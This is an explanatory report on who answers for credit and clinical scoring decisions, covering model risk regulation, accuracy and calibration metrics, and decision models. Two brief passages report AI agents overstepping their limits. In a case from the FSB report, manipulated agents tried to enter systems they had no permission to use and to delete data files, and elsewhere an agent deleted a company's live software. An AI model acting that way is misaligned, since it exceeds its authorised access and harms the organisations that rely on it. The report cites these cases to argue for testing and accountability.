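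Adding a person to an automated process can therefore make it look more accountable than it is. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, argue that overseers without adequate training, competence or authority could be worse than none, because they create a false sense of legitimacy. The person may also not feel responsible. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* cites growing evidence that AI weakens users' sense of responsibility for the consequences of their decisions.

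### What the expert panel agreed on

In September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group asked a panel of AI experts whether they agreed with the statement "Responsible governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail." SmarterArticles reports that of the 29 who responded, 72% agreed or strongly agreed, 17% disagreed or strongly disagreed, and 10% were neutral.

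Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore warned that talk of agents "deciding" makes it easier for firms and governments to evade responsibility. The researcher Kate Crawford similarly criticized companies in Fortune (2026) for excusing themselves by saying the algorithm did it. But Tshilidzi Marwala of United Nations University held that treating agents as autonomous doesn't necessarily make governance fail, and Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management thought it might be fine when the stakes are lower.

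This result counts against Matthias, because the majority wanted people to answer for what agents do, which assumes that people can. The question was also about agents rather than scores, and respondents gave opinions about governance rather than cases in which it had failed.

The article's recommendations include naming an accountable human for every decision and governing the whole system so that responsibility reaches the developers and the company that uses it. SmarterArticles notes a tension between the two, because a company can name someone far more easily than it can share responsibility among everyone involved. If the company names a loan officer who cannot change the score, it has followed the first recommendation and created a moral crumple zone.

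### Whether an accurate prediction justifies a decision

Even if a bank fixed all of these problems and a director with full authority answered for every refusal, some critics would still object to how the bank decides.

Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan make this objection in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), which examines systems that use machine learning to predict something about a person's future and decide how to treat that person based on the prediction. They argue that predictive accuracy alone does not make such decisions legitimate, although developers defend the systems as accurate, fair and efficient. They examined eight consequential applications, concluded that their criticisms applied to all of them, and argued that redesigning the systems would not easily solve the problems. They want developers to have to show that a system is not harmful.

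They also argue that a good prediction can lead to a bad decision, as it could have for the asthma patients in the pneumonia example. Lenders can make a similar but less dramatic mistake. A credit score estimates whether someone would default on the kind of loan that past borrowers received, not whether a smaller loan or a different repayment date would prevent the default.

The system may also predict the wrong thing. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, observes that need becomes a predicted cost, merit a score and opportunity an eligibility threshold. Someone has to choose these substitutes, partly on the basis of values. A hospital could predict the cost of a patient's care perfectly and still have no good reason to treat cost as a measure of need.

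The decision may also have been unfair to the self-employed applicant, who lost the loan because other self-employed people had defaulted slightly more often. The two-fact scorecard did not include the applicant's own repayment history.

Supporters can answer that loan officers generalise too, and that a lender who ignored group statistics would have to charge careful borrowers for other people's defaults. This answer is fairly good for ordinary loans, because repayment is close to what a lender legitimately needs to know. It is much weaker for medical care or public benefits, where people may be entitled to help whatever a model predicts about them. Even Huq would keep machines away from decisions that depend on a moral judgement. The objection is therefore a reason to limit where institutions use scores, even when someone is named to take responsibility.

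### Discretion, mercy and the unusual case

Two branch managers in the interview study described customers whose bankruptcies had followed medical-insurance problems or natural disasters. The managers' experience suggested that the machine's decision did not fully reflect these circumstances. But Lee and colleagues report that the system gave workers few ways to record an exception, add context or change the result.

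Part of this complaint is about accuracy. If people who went bankrupt after a flood repay better than other bankrupt people, the developer can add the cause of bankruptcy to the model. Even if they repay no better, a branch manager might believe they deserve a second chance. A more accurate model would not supply that reason for lending, because it isn't a prediction about repayment.

Mercy means treating someone more gently than the rule requires, for reasons particular to that person. It requires someone who has the discretion to depart from the rule and pays enough attention to notice a fact nobody listed in advance. A bank can program exceptions, such as one for declared disaster areas, but only for hardships it has thought of. People who value mercy object even when the machine refuses a loan that a person would also have refused, because nobody considered whether to make an exception.

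But people grant mercy unevenly, as the spread in US judges' sentences showed. A loan officer who can bend the rules for a flood victim can also bend them for a friend. So the argument supports giving some employees the authority to make exceptions, with a recorded reason for each, but it doesn't show that people should go back to deciding every case. Automation bias and fading skills may affect how well employees use that authority.

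### Responsibility without a guilty individual

One reply to Matthias is that an organisation can be responsible even when no individual is to blame, which Bovens's definition allows. A bank chooses whether to use a scoring system, which supplier to buy from and how many defaults to accept, and a regulator can question all three choices even if every employee behaved reasonably. The law can also make a firm pay for some harms without proof of fault.

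Some philosophers argue that AI creates an abundance of responsibility, because many people share responsibility for the same harm. Medsker and Virmani worry about a responsibility vacuum, but they still trace an AI agent's decision to delete a company's live software back to the people who defined its permissions, designed its training and authorised its use. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that nobody is responsible. It helps the refused applicant less, because the applicant needs one of those people to deal with the complaint and may hear from each of them that it is someone else's job.

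People can also accept responsibility in advance. Someone who knowingly uses an unpredictable machine can hardly use its unpredictability as an excuse afterwards. SmarterArticles mentions a Harvard proposal to classify AI agents as medieval English law classified dogs, foxes and wolves, so that liability falls on whoever actually controls the agent.

This reply suits scoring particularly well, because people can often estimate how many errors a system will make without knowing where they will occur. Nobody at a hospital that uses eCART can say which alerts will be false, but its managers can estimate roughly how many will be from the comparison by Edelson and colleagues. They can decide whether that number is acceptable, plan for the consequences and answer for the decision later. They can do this without making the individual predictions that Matthias's first premise seems to require.

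However, accepting responsibility has to be voluntary and informed. An executive who buys a scoring system can meet that condition, but a junior employee whose name the company has put on a form may have accepted responsibility only to keep the job.

A third reply is that human institutions had such gaps long before they used machine learning. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote about the problem of many hands in government, and loan officers could always refuse people for reasons they never wrote down. This is true, and it undermines any comparison with an imaginary past in which somebody answered for everything, but it gives no reason to make the gaps larger. A fault in a widely sold model can affect applicants at every lender that uses it, while a prejudiced loan officer harms only the applicants that officer handles.

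A narrow form of Matthias's argument survives these replies. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) call the problem a culpability gap, meaning that no one may deserve blame, and distinguish it from gaps in accountability. Some culpability gaps are probably unavoidable, as when a well-tested and carefully supervised score misses a patient's decline. The hospital can still explain what happened, change its practice and compensate the patient.

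The argument about workers is harder to answer. A bank can publicly accept full responsibility for its scoring system and still leave its loan officers with no reasons to give and no power to correct a mistake. That would satisfy the first two replies but would not help the officers.

Matthias has since put more weight on power, arguing in The Irish Times (2023) that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule". This kind of gap doesn't depend on unpredictable machines, because everyone may know which company is responsible and still be unable to hold it accountable.

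## The case that institutions can keep both, under conditions

Most financial regulators and many medical AI researchers think a bank or hospital can rely on scores and still answer for the results, as long as an identifiable institution takes responsibility for the scoring system from the first proposal until it is switched off. People inside that institution must also have the authority to change the system or stop using it.

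The institution also has to know which systems it uses, roughly how often they go wrong, and who must act when they get worse. Banks already have a procedure for this, called model risk management.

### A scorecard's life inside a bank

The current US guidance on model risk dates from 17 April 2026, when the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced guidance from 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. This definition includes a loan scorecard built by regression but excludes a fixed rule with no such theory behind it, such as refusing everyone under 18.

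The procedure starts with an inventory of the models a bank uses or is developing. The US agencies leave its contents largely to the bank. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, offered a fuller list in its June 2026 consultation report, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. Under the FSB's list, an entry can include the system's purpose, forbidden uses, data sources, known limitations and test results, and who is accountable for it. For the two-fact scorecard described earlier, the entry might state that the bank built it for personal loans and name the manager in charge. If the small-business team began to use the same scorecard, an auditor could see from the entry that nobody had tested it for that purpose.

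For validation, the US agencies want "effective challenge", by which they mean critical analysis from experts who know the subject, are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing in the bank to get changes made. Standing matters most for accountability, because a validator who can only write a memo cannot get changes made, much as a loan officer may be able to explain a refusal but not alter it.

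A validator of the scorecard would first examine its design, asking why the developer used only the debt ratio and the type of employment, and what the developer assumed about rejected applicants. The validator would then compare predicted defaults with actual ones, preferably for loans made after the period covered by the developer's data. Banks generally validate a model before they first use it. The agencies accept that an urgent business need may lead a bank to use a model before validating it, and in that case they advise the bank to limit the model's use or watch it more closely.

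Monitoring continues after launch because borrowers, products and the economy change. Suppose the scorecard gives borrowers who score about 540 a 13.8% chance of default, but their default rate rises to 20%. The bank could recalibrate the scorecard so that 540 points correspond to the higher risk, or rebuild the model. The agencies also mention "overlays", which are adjustments a bank makes to a model's output. Since a default can take two years to appear, a sensible bank would also look for earlier signs, such as a change in the mix of applicants.

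The last stage is withdrawing the model. Canada's Guideline E-23 treats this as a separate stage, while the US agencies do not and leave each bank's policy to determine how to respond when a model deteriorates. A bank has good reason to set a limit in advance, because otherwise the managers who earn revenue from a failing model will argue with the validators about whether it has failed. For example, the bank could stop automatic approvals if defaults exceed the forecast by 50% for two consecutive quarters.

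All of this is harder when a bank buys a model from a vendor that keeps its method secret, but the agencies still advise the bank to understand the design and check the results. This partly answers Bednarz and Przhedetsky's complaint about lenders that rely on a supplier's claims. A lender can compare a secret model's predictions with repayments, though that comparison won't show why the model rejected a particular applicant.

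### How firmly the duties bind

The US guidance has little force of its own. The agencies state that they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it, although they can still act against violations of law and unsafe practices caused by poor management of model risk. They expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The guidance also leaves out generative AI and AI agents, which the agencies describe as new and rapidly evolving. A decision model that only returns probabilities would seem to be covered, but a chatbot that answered the same question about the same applicant would not be, even if the bank acted on the answer in the same way.

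On the same day, the OCC rescinded its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026). It also announced that the agencies would soon ask for information on banks' use of AI. Supervisors may be doing more in private. *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, a June 2026 news report in The Financial Express, relied on unnamed sources because the discussions were confidential.

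Canada is moving towards wider coverage. The new version of *Guideline E-23*, from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), takes effect on 1 May 2027. The version in force until then covers only institutions that take deposits. According to Mondaq's *OSFI quarterly release*, the new one covers all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers, and prohibits no modelling technique. Its definition of a model includes methods based on judgement as well as statistics and machine learning. Some of those consulted wanted a narrower definition, but OSFI kept the broad one and told institutions to match their effort to each model's risk rating. A Canadian insurer that used a points table drawn up by experts, much as the Royal College of Physicians drew up NEWS2, would probably have to list it as a model, while a US bank using such a table might not have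 to.

Both countries define model risk mainly by its financial consequences, which limits what the procedure can do for the people being scored. A borrower wrongly approved at 560 points may default and cost the bank thousands of dollars, so validators have a strong reason to look for such cases. An applicant wrongly refused at 532 costs the bank only the profit on one loan, and the bank's data never show that the applicant would have repaid. A bank could follow every step of model risk management and pay little attention to the second kind of mistake. Other laws have to cover it, including the US requirement to give refused applicants reasons.

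The United Kingdom's approach starts with people rather than models. Its Senior Managers Regime makes named individuals responsible for a firm's regulated activities. The regime dates from 2016, when confidence in financial oversight was low after the financial crisis, according to the government consultation response *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026). Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI* (2026) explains that these managers must take reasonable steps to prevent regulatory breaches.

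The Mills Review, which Sheldon Mills led for a UK regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), defended this arrangement in July 2026. Firms racing to adopt AI might treat fines as a cost of doing business, but under the regime "individuals, not firms, remain personally accountable" (quoted in A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, 2026). No firm that spoke to the review wanted to change that.

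Unlike the worker in Elish's moral crumple zone, a senior manager can refuse to buy a system, pay for better tests or order staff to stop using it. But managers don't yet know how much they must do. CMS's *The Mills Review* calls the meaning of "reasonable steps" for AI an open question. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that Parliament's Treasury Committee asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of 2026 on the level of assurance it expects from senior managers. Until the standard is clear, a manager may block a useful system out of caution, or act carelessly and argue afterwards that the rules were vague.

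The FSB's final report, published in October 2026, lists 12 voluntary practices for financial firms. The June draft made the board and senior management responsible for setting limits, which could include a ban on fully automated decisions in critical areas of the business. It also described the "three lines of defence" that many banks use, in which the business unit that uses a model manages its risks, a separate risk team checks that work, and auditors check both. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) recounts a case from the final report that shows the value of testing before launch. A large life insurer found that people could manipulate its AI agents into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files.

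### Developer, hospital and clinician

Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, argues that healthcare organisations do not always settle who is responsible for designing, buying, testing, monitoring and correcting clinical AI. Agyei calls this an "accountability vacuum" but does not mean that the law is absent. The claim is milder than Matthias's because somebody could take on each of these duties. Too often, though, no one has assigned them or checked that the work gets done.

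As a remedy, Agyei proposes a framework that covers the system's whole life, including who monitors it, who investigates incidents, and how patients learn of a problem and seek redress. It separates legal liability from professional accountability, the hospital's own governance and oversight by regulators. Agyei doesn't suggest that the law already imposes every duty in the framework.

For a score that warns when patients are getting worse, such a framework would divide the work roughly between the developer, the hospital, and the nurse or doctor. The developer chooses the outcome to predict and the data to learn from, so it should test the score, tell hospitals which patients it suits and repair faults. The hospital decides whether to buy the score. It should try the score on its own patients, set the alert threshold, make sure enough staff can respond to alerts, and switch the system off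 if it performs badly. The nurse or doctor examines the patient, decides on care and reports scores that look wrong. The nurse should not have to answer for a laboratory feed that stopped working overnight.

Two of Agyei's cases show why the division matters. In one, a risk algorithm disadvantaged Black patients because it relied on the cost of care. The fault lay in the choice of what to predict, and a doctor looking at one patient's score could hardly have found it. In the other, nurses screening for diabetic eye disease in ordinary clinics in Thailand struggled to take photographs clear enough for the software. The developer could not have discovered this from a clean set of test images and needed the clinics to report it.

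This dependence is the main reason some researchers distrust a neat division of responsibility. In *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems*, Bagave, Westberg and colleagues (2025) describe a continuing dispute over whether the parties should divide responsibility or share it. They favour joint accountability for decisions made with AI, partly to avoid scapegoating. They argue that regulators tend to specify what developers and hospitals should achieve but not how. Explanations of a model's output can help the parties exchange information, but Bagave and colleagues do not consider explainability a complete solution.

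Under joint accountability, a patient could be passed from one party to the next, like the refused loan applicant. A hospital could avoid this by being the patient's single point of contact and keeping a contractual right to demand records and repairs from the developer. The parties would still share the work of finding the fault, but the patient would not have to organise it.

### Which medical software regulators check

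In the United States, much depends on whether software counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts programs that support clinical decisions if they meet four conditions:

- The program does not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
- It supports or advises a health professional.
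- The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation and so does not have to rely primarily on the program.

In 2022 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) read the exemption narrowly and generally treated a program as a device if it gave one specific recommendation instead of a set of options. It relaxed that position in January 2026 and now does not intend to enforce device rules against a program that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, provided the program meets the exemption's other conditions.

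Software that reads mammograms, like the system in the Swedish screening trial, remains a medical device because it analyses images. A program that compares a patient's record with published guidelines and shows how it reached its result can fall outside FDA review. Warning scores are harder to classify because a nurse with a few minutes to respond may not have time to review the basis for a score, and a proprietary formula may leave little to review.

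The exemption therefore depends heavily on the clinician. The FDA does not check a qualifying program's accuracy before hospitals use it, on the assumption that a professional can recognise bad advice. That may be reasonable for a reminder about drug doses, but it is a lot to expect of someone looking at a probability that software has calculated from dozens of measurements.

The European Union's AI Act covers both sectors. It classifies AI systems as high-risk if they assess people's creditworthiness, with an exception for detecting financial fraud, or if they price life and health insurance for individuals. Medical AI usually becomes high-risk under a different rule, which applies when the software is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires an outside body to assess it. Bagave and colleagues describe healthcare AI in general as high-risk, but the Act's test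 is narrower and would not normally include a program that only schedules appointments.

The Act's duties on developers resemble a bank's model risk management, but they are legally binding. Bagave and colleagues list a continuous risk management system, suitable data, technical documentation, event records, clear instructions, a way for people to intervene, and appropriate accuracy and security. A bank or hospital that deploys a system must follow its instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority, and monitor the system in use. Banks can meet some of these obligations through the governance rules they already follow under financial law, so they need fewer new routines than a hospital that has never kept an inventory of its models.

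The Act's timetable has been less stable than its duties. As adopted in 2024, the Act set deadlines of 2 August 2026 for credit scoring systems and 2 August 2027 for AI in medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. Lenders and device makers planning around the original dates should check them against the amended law.

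### Why hospitals find this harder

A bank supervisor has continuing authority over the institution that uses the model. Its examiners can ask for the bank's model inventory, read the validation reports and question the managers who chose the threshold. The FDA's authority centres on the product, so it may review a device before sale and act on reported faults, but it does not visit each hospital to check whether the threshold suits the number of nurses on the ward.

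Hospitals also depend on their suppliers. In a 2023 survey of US hospitals, published by Nong and colleagues in Health Affairs in 2025, 65% used predictive models, and 79% of those got models from the company that supplied their electronic records. Among hospitals with such models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own patients and 44% had tested them for bias. The hospitals reported this themselves, and their answers don't show how good the tests were or what the hospitals did after a poor result. Even so, roughly four in ten had not met the most basic condition of this view, which is to find out whether the model works where they use it.

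Hospitals have evidence they can use to test a tool that predicts whether patients will get worse. They usually learn within days whether a patient did, for patients with low scores as well as high ones. A bank waits longer and sees results only for the loans it made. Hospital staff may prevent the deterioration that a score predicted, which complicates the results, but a competent analyst can allow for some of that. Many hospitals lack such an analyst, or a contract that lets them inspect the tool, or a supervisor who asks whether they tested it.

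Banks can also overlook a risk they share, because each can validate its own copy of a model while many rely on the same supplier. The Mills Review warned that regulators may have a limited view of this concentration, so they could miss a shared fault until it had affected customers of several firms.

### Paperwork and consequences

Critics can accept that these procedures exist and still doubt that they change anything. A bank may have a complete inventory, a signed validation report and minutes showing that the board discussed AI, while its refusal of the applicant with the missing credit limit still stands. The bank writes most of those records about itself. US agencies have strengthened the complaint by promising not to criticise banks that disregard their guidance. *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, objects that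 the guidance leaves bankers to sort out many concerns about AI themselves, particularly about agents.

Defenders reply that authorities can act on the records. An examiner who finds that a bank's own validators reported a fault and that managers ignored it for a year has strong evidence of an unsafe practice. Companies that breach the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems can also be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

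Regulators sometimes fine individuals as well. In 2018 the UK bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform, and many of them lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the soundness of UK banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to oversee the supplier. A bank that buys a scoring model relies on its supplier in a similar way, though this case did not involve scoring.

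One fine, imposed five years after the failure, shows that a regulator can penalize a senior manager, but not how often this happens. The money did not go to the customers. Supervisors could provide better evidence by publishing how many models banks had changed or withdrawn after poor validation results, and how many of the people those models had refused received a second decision.

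## What an accuracy score measures and what it misses

Validators, supervisors and courts all need to measure how well a score works, and accuracy is the most familiar measure. It counts every mistake equally, but mistakes in lending and medicine seldom do equal harm. It also can only be calculated where somebody knows the right answer, and in both fields many right answers never become known.

### A less accurate model that loses less money

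Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans and 100 of them would default. A lender that approves everyone decides correctly 900 times, so its accuracy is 90%. It then adopts a model that refuses 150 applicants, 60 of whom would have defaulted. The lender is now right about those 60 and about the 810 approved borrowers who repay. Its accuracy is therefore 87%, so by accuracy alone, using the model is worse than approving everyone.

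But a default costs this lender 5,000, while refusing a good borrower costs it only 500 in lost profit. Approving everyone leads to 100 defaults, which cost 500,000. With the model, 40 defaulters still get loans, which costs 200,000, and the lender turns away 90 good borrowers, which costs 45,000. The total is 245,000, less than half the cost of approving everyone.

The lender could also set a stricter threshold and refuse 300 people, 80 of whom would default.

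| | Approve everyone | Refuse 150 | Refuse 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defaulters refused | 0 | 60 | 80 |
| Good borrowers refused | 0 | 90 | 220 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 87% | 76% |
| Lender's loss | 500,000 | 245,000 | 210,000 |
| Approved loans repaid | 90% | 95.3% | 97.1% |

Both accuracy and the lender's loss fall from left to right. Refusing an applicant whose probability of default is p saves money when p × 5,000 exceeds (1 − p) × 500, which happens when p is above 1/11, or about 9.1%. A lender that wanted the highest accuracy would set its threshold at 50% and refuse only applicants who were more likely than not to default.

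The figure of 500 covers only the lender's lost profit, not the losses of the applicant, who may borrow elsewhere at a higher rate or go without a car. Moving from 150 refusals to 300 saves the lender 100,000 in defaults but turns away 130 more good borrowers. If each wrongful refusal cost more than about 769 in total, including the applicant's losses, the stricter threshold would do more harm than it prevented, but the lender would still prefer it.

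### Outcomes the lender never sees

The accuracy figures in this example depend on knowing whether each of the 1,000 applicants would have repaid. A real lender that refused 150 of them would see the results of only 850 loans, of which 810, or 95.3%, were repaid. It would not find out that 90 of the people it refused would also have repaid.

Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision selects which cases get an outcome, or label. The 95.3% would be the same whether all 150 refused applicants would have defaulted or none would, but the lender's true accuracy would be 96% in the first case and 81% in the second. The lender can't determine from its own records which figure is closer to the truth. The repayment rate also rises as the lender gets stricter, so a manager who graded loan officers on it would reward those who refused the most people.

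A lender can get some of the missing information by approving a random sample of the people its model rejects. If it approved 30 of the 150, it could expect about 12 defaults and would lose roughly 51,000 more than by refusing them all. That is expensive, but the lender would learn that most of the rejected applicants would have repaid.

A cheaper method uses differences between decision-makers. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) starts with the cases that the most lenient decision-makers approved, whose outcomes are known. It then has a model refuse the riskiest of these until the model is as strict as a stricter decision-maker, and compares their failure rates. This works only if chance largely determines who handles which case. Mullainathan and Obermeyer's comparison of emergency doctors' shifts relied on a similar idea.

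### Measuring the probabilities themselves

The lender needs reliable default probabilities to use the 9.1% threshold. Accuracy is a poor check on them because it depends only on whether each probability falls on the correct side of the threshold. With a 50% threshold, predicted default chances of 1% and 49% count as equally correct if the borrower repays.

The Brier score measures how far each stated probability was from what happened:

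Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here N is the number of cases, pᵢ is the probability stated for case i, and yᵢ is 1 if the borrower defaulted and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better, and a perfect forecaster scores 0.

A forecaster cannot improve its expected Brier score by exaggerating. Suppose a borrower's real chance of default is q and the model states p. The expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

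The model cannot change the second term, q(1 − q), which reflects how unpredictable the borrower is. The first term is smallest when p equals q. For a borrower with a 40% chance of default, predicting 40% gives an expected penalty of 0.24, compared with 0.40 for predicting 0% and 0.49 for predicting 90%.

In the loan example, predicting a 10% chance of default for every applicant produces a Brier score of 0.090. A model that predicts 40% for the 150 riskiest applicants and 4.7% for everyone else scores 0.074. The model that saves the lender money therefore has the better (lower) Brier score, even though it is less accurate.

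Expected calibration error measures calibration alone. The analyst sorts cases into bins by stated probability, often ten of them, and compares the average probability in each bin with how often the outcome occurred:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |observed frequency in bin b − average stated probability in bin b|

where n_b is the number of cases in the bin. If the model had given those 150 applicants a 60% chance of default instead of 40%, the gap of 20 points would affect 15% of cases, and the calibration error would be 0.03.

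A model can have a low calibration error and still not be useful. A model that gives every applicant a 10% chance of default has a calibration error of zero, because 10% of the applicants do default, but the lender cannot use it to decide whom to refuse. Analysts therefore usually report a third number, the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen good one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect. The AUC measures only how well the model ranks cases, not how well calibrated it is.

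### An accurate prediction of the wrong outcome

In all these formulas, y is whatever the organisation recorded. If the organisation cares about something else, a good score can be misleading.

The cost-based algorithm among Agyei's cases was a commercial product that many US health systems used to choose patients for programmes offering extra help to people with complex needs. Its developer had assumed, plausibly, that sicker people cost more. In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined its scores for about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients at a large hospital. The algorithm predicted cost well. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs, so an auditor checking calibration by race would have found little wrong.

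Among patients whose scores were high enough for automatic referral to the programme, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white ones, partly because they had less access to care, and the algorithm reproduced that pattern. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of automatic referrals from 17.7% to 46.5%. When they worked with the developer to predict a mixture of health and cost rather than cost alone, the bias fell by 84%.

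No amount of further testing against cost would have exposed this fault. It took a separate record of illness.

### The same score in another hospital

A score can also predict the right outcome well where its developer built it but poorly elsewhere. Epic, the company behind the deterioration index at RWJBarnabas, also sells a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic's own documents reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, 2021).

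At the threshold studied, the sepsis model flagged 18% of all stays and still missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged patients had it. Sepsis occurred in about 7% of stays, so a hospital that never raised an alarm would have been right about 93% of the time. This is another reason not to rely on accuracy alone when a condition is rare.

Differences between hospitals explain only some of the gap. Wong and colleagues also defined sepsis differently from Epic. A later Michigan study, by Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) in *NEJM AI*, found that the model did about as well as chance when judged only on scores calculated before clinicians recognised the illness. Its inputs had apparently included signs of what doctors already suspected, such as the tests and treatments they ordered. Counting the later scores therefore overstates how useful the model is to a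 nurse who needs a warning in time to act.

Epic released a revised model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data. To find out whether the new version works, a hospital has to repeat the test locally and count only the scores that arrive early enough to help.

### Calibration and equal error rates

Even when the outcome is well chosen and the local test is careful, a problem remains if groups differ in how often the outcome occurs. Suppose the 1,000 loan applicants, 100 of whom would default, belong to group A, and another 1,000, 200 of whom would default, belong to group B. The lender wants a refusal to indicate the same risk of default in both groups, so that 40% of the people it refuses in each would have defaulted. It also wants to refuse 60% of those who would default in each group.

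In group A the lender refuses 150 people, including 90 of the 900 good borrowers, or 10%. In group B it has to refuse 300 people to catch 120 defaulters. The other 180 would have repaid their loans, and they make up 22.5% of the group's 800 good borrowers. A good borrower in group B is therefore more than twice as likely to be wrongly refused as one in group A.

The general relationship is

false positive rate = [r / (1 − r)] × [(1 − v) / v] × (1 − m),

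where r is the group's default rate, v is the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted, and m is the share of defaulters the model misses. If v and m are the same for both groups and r is different, the false positive rates must be different too. The lender could bring group B's rate down to 10% by refusing only 200 people, 120 of them defaulters. But then 60% of its refusals in group B would be correct and only 40% in group A, so it would be holding group A to a harsher standard.

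Chouldechova (2017) derived this relationship in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved more broadly that a score calibrated within each group cannot also treat the groups equally on both kinds of error, except in special cases such as perfect prediction or equal rates of the outcome.

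More data or a better algorithm can shrink the conflict by reducing errors, but neither will remove it. A bank has to decide which kind of equality matters more, and a regulator can reasonably ask who made that decision and why. The regulator should also ask where the default rates came from, since a lender that has refused most applicants from group B knows little about how that group repays.

### Decision models

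Decision models make these issues more pressing because they give a probability for almost any question a bank or hospital can write down. Goldstuck (2026), in *Signpost*, describes the market's rapid growth. The start-up TypeSafe AI launched Jev on 15 September 2026, OpenAI announced a limited preview of its Decisions API on 29 September, and Amazon's cloud business followed two days later. Microsoft released a model in October (Smith, *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model*, 2026), and Google entered the market in November (Deutscher, *Google enters decision model market with Gemini Decisions API*, 2026).

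A user sends Jev a description of a case and one or more questions with fixed answers. Each answer can be a choice among up to 255 options, a position on a scale, or the probability that a statement is true. A bank could ask Jev whether an applicant is likely to fall behind on payments without supplying any past accounts, whereas the developer of a loan scorecard needs thousands of them before scoring the first applicant. Goldstuck lists fraud checks, insurance claims and loan applications among the possible uses.

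TypeSafe says it trains Jev so that its probabilities match observed frequencies. *Typed Decision Models* (2026), an audit of the early evidence, notes that the company publishes no results on public benchmarks and instead compares Jev with the average answer of two leading AI models. This comparison measures agreement, and Jev could agree with both models where both are wrong. Microsoft claims that its model has the highest accuracy across 36 benchmarks. Smith warns that when developers train or test a decision model with the help of a larger model, the larger model's mistakes may carry over, and advises companies to test the probabilities on their own labelled data.

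### Jev on medical questions

*Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026) tested Jev on four sets of multiple-choice questions and compared it with GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model that writes text and can reason before answering.

| Task | Questions | Jev's accuracy | GPT-6 Sol's accuracy | Share of Jev's answers at 90% or more | Accuracy of those answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research questions, answered from an abstract | 500 | 78.4% | 78.2% | 76.8% | 87.8% |
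| Medical exam questions | 1,373 | 74.8% | 82.7% | 52.9% | 93.4% |
| Difficult published diagnoses | 915 | 59.8% | 82.4% | 17.3% | 75.9% |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* cases | 34 | 61.8% | 82.4% | Not reported | Not reported |

Jev did best when a single text contained the answer and much worse when it had to work out a diagnosis from a long case. The last row covers so few cases that the difference could be due to chance. Readers of the journal did worse than either model, choosing the correct diagnosis about 31% of the time, but anyone could vote, and their expertise is unknown. Jev answered all 2,822 questions, plus one more that the table's sources count, for eight cents.

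 The extra item was a journal case whose final diagnosis had not yet appeared.

On the exam questions, Jev's stated probabilities matched its accuracy more closely than GPT-6 Sol's did, with a calibration error of 0.063 against 0.146. GPT-6 Sol made fewer mistakes and had the better Brier score, 0.316 against 0.343 on a scale from 0 to 2, where lower is better. A hospital might want to accept a model's most confident answers automatically and send the rest to a doctor. When Jev gave an answer a probability of at least 90%, it was right 93.4% of the time. GPT-6 Sol was right about 94% of the time on a similar share of questions, the ones where its stated probability was highest.

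Jev rarely identified questions as unanswerable. The correct response to 162 exam questions was "I don't know or cannot answer", and Jev chose it for 17 of them (10.5%). GPT-6 Sol did so for 8.6%. A hundred of these questions were about an organ that does not exist, and Jev picked an ordinary medical answer for 52 of them. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho had not told either model that some questions were unanswerable. In earlier research, doing so raised an older model's rate of choosing the correct response from 3.7% to around half, so a hospital may be able to fix part of the problem by wording its questions better.

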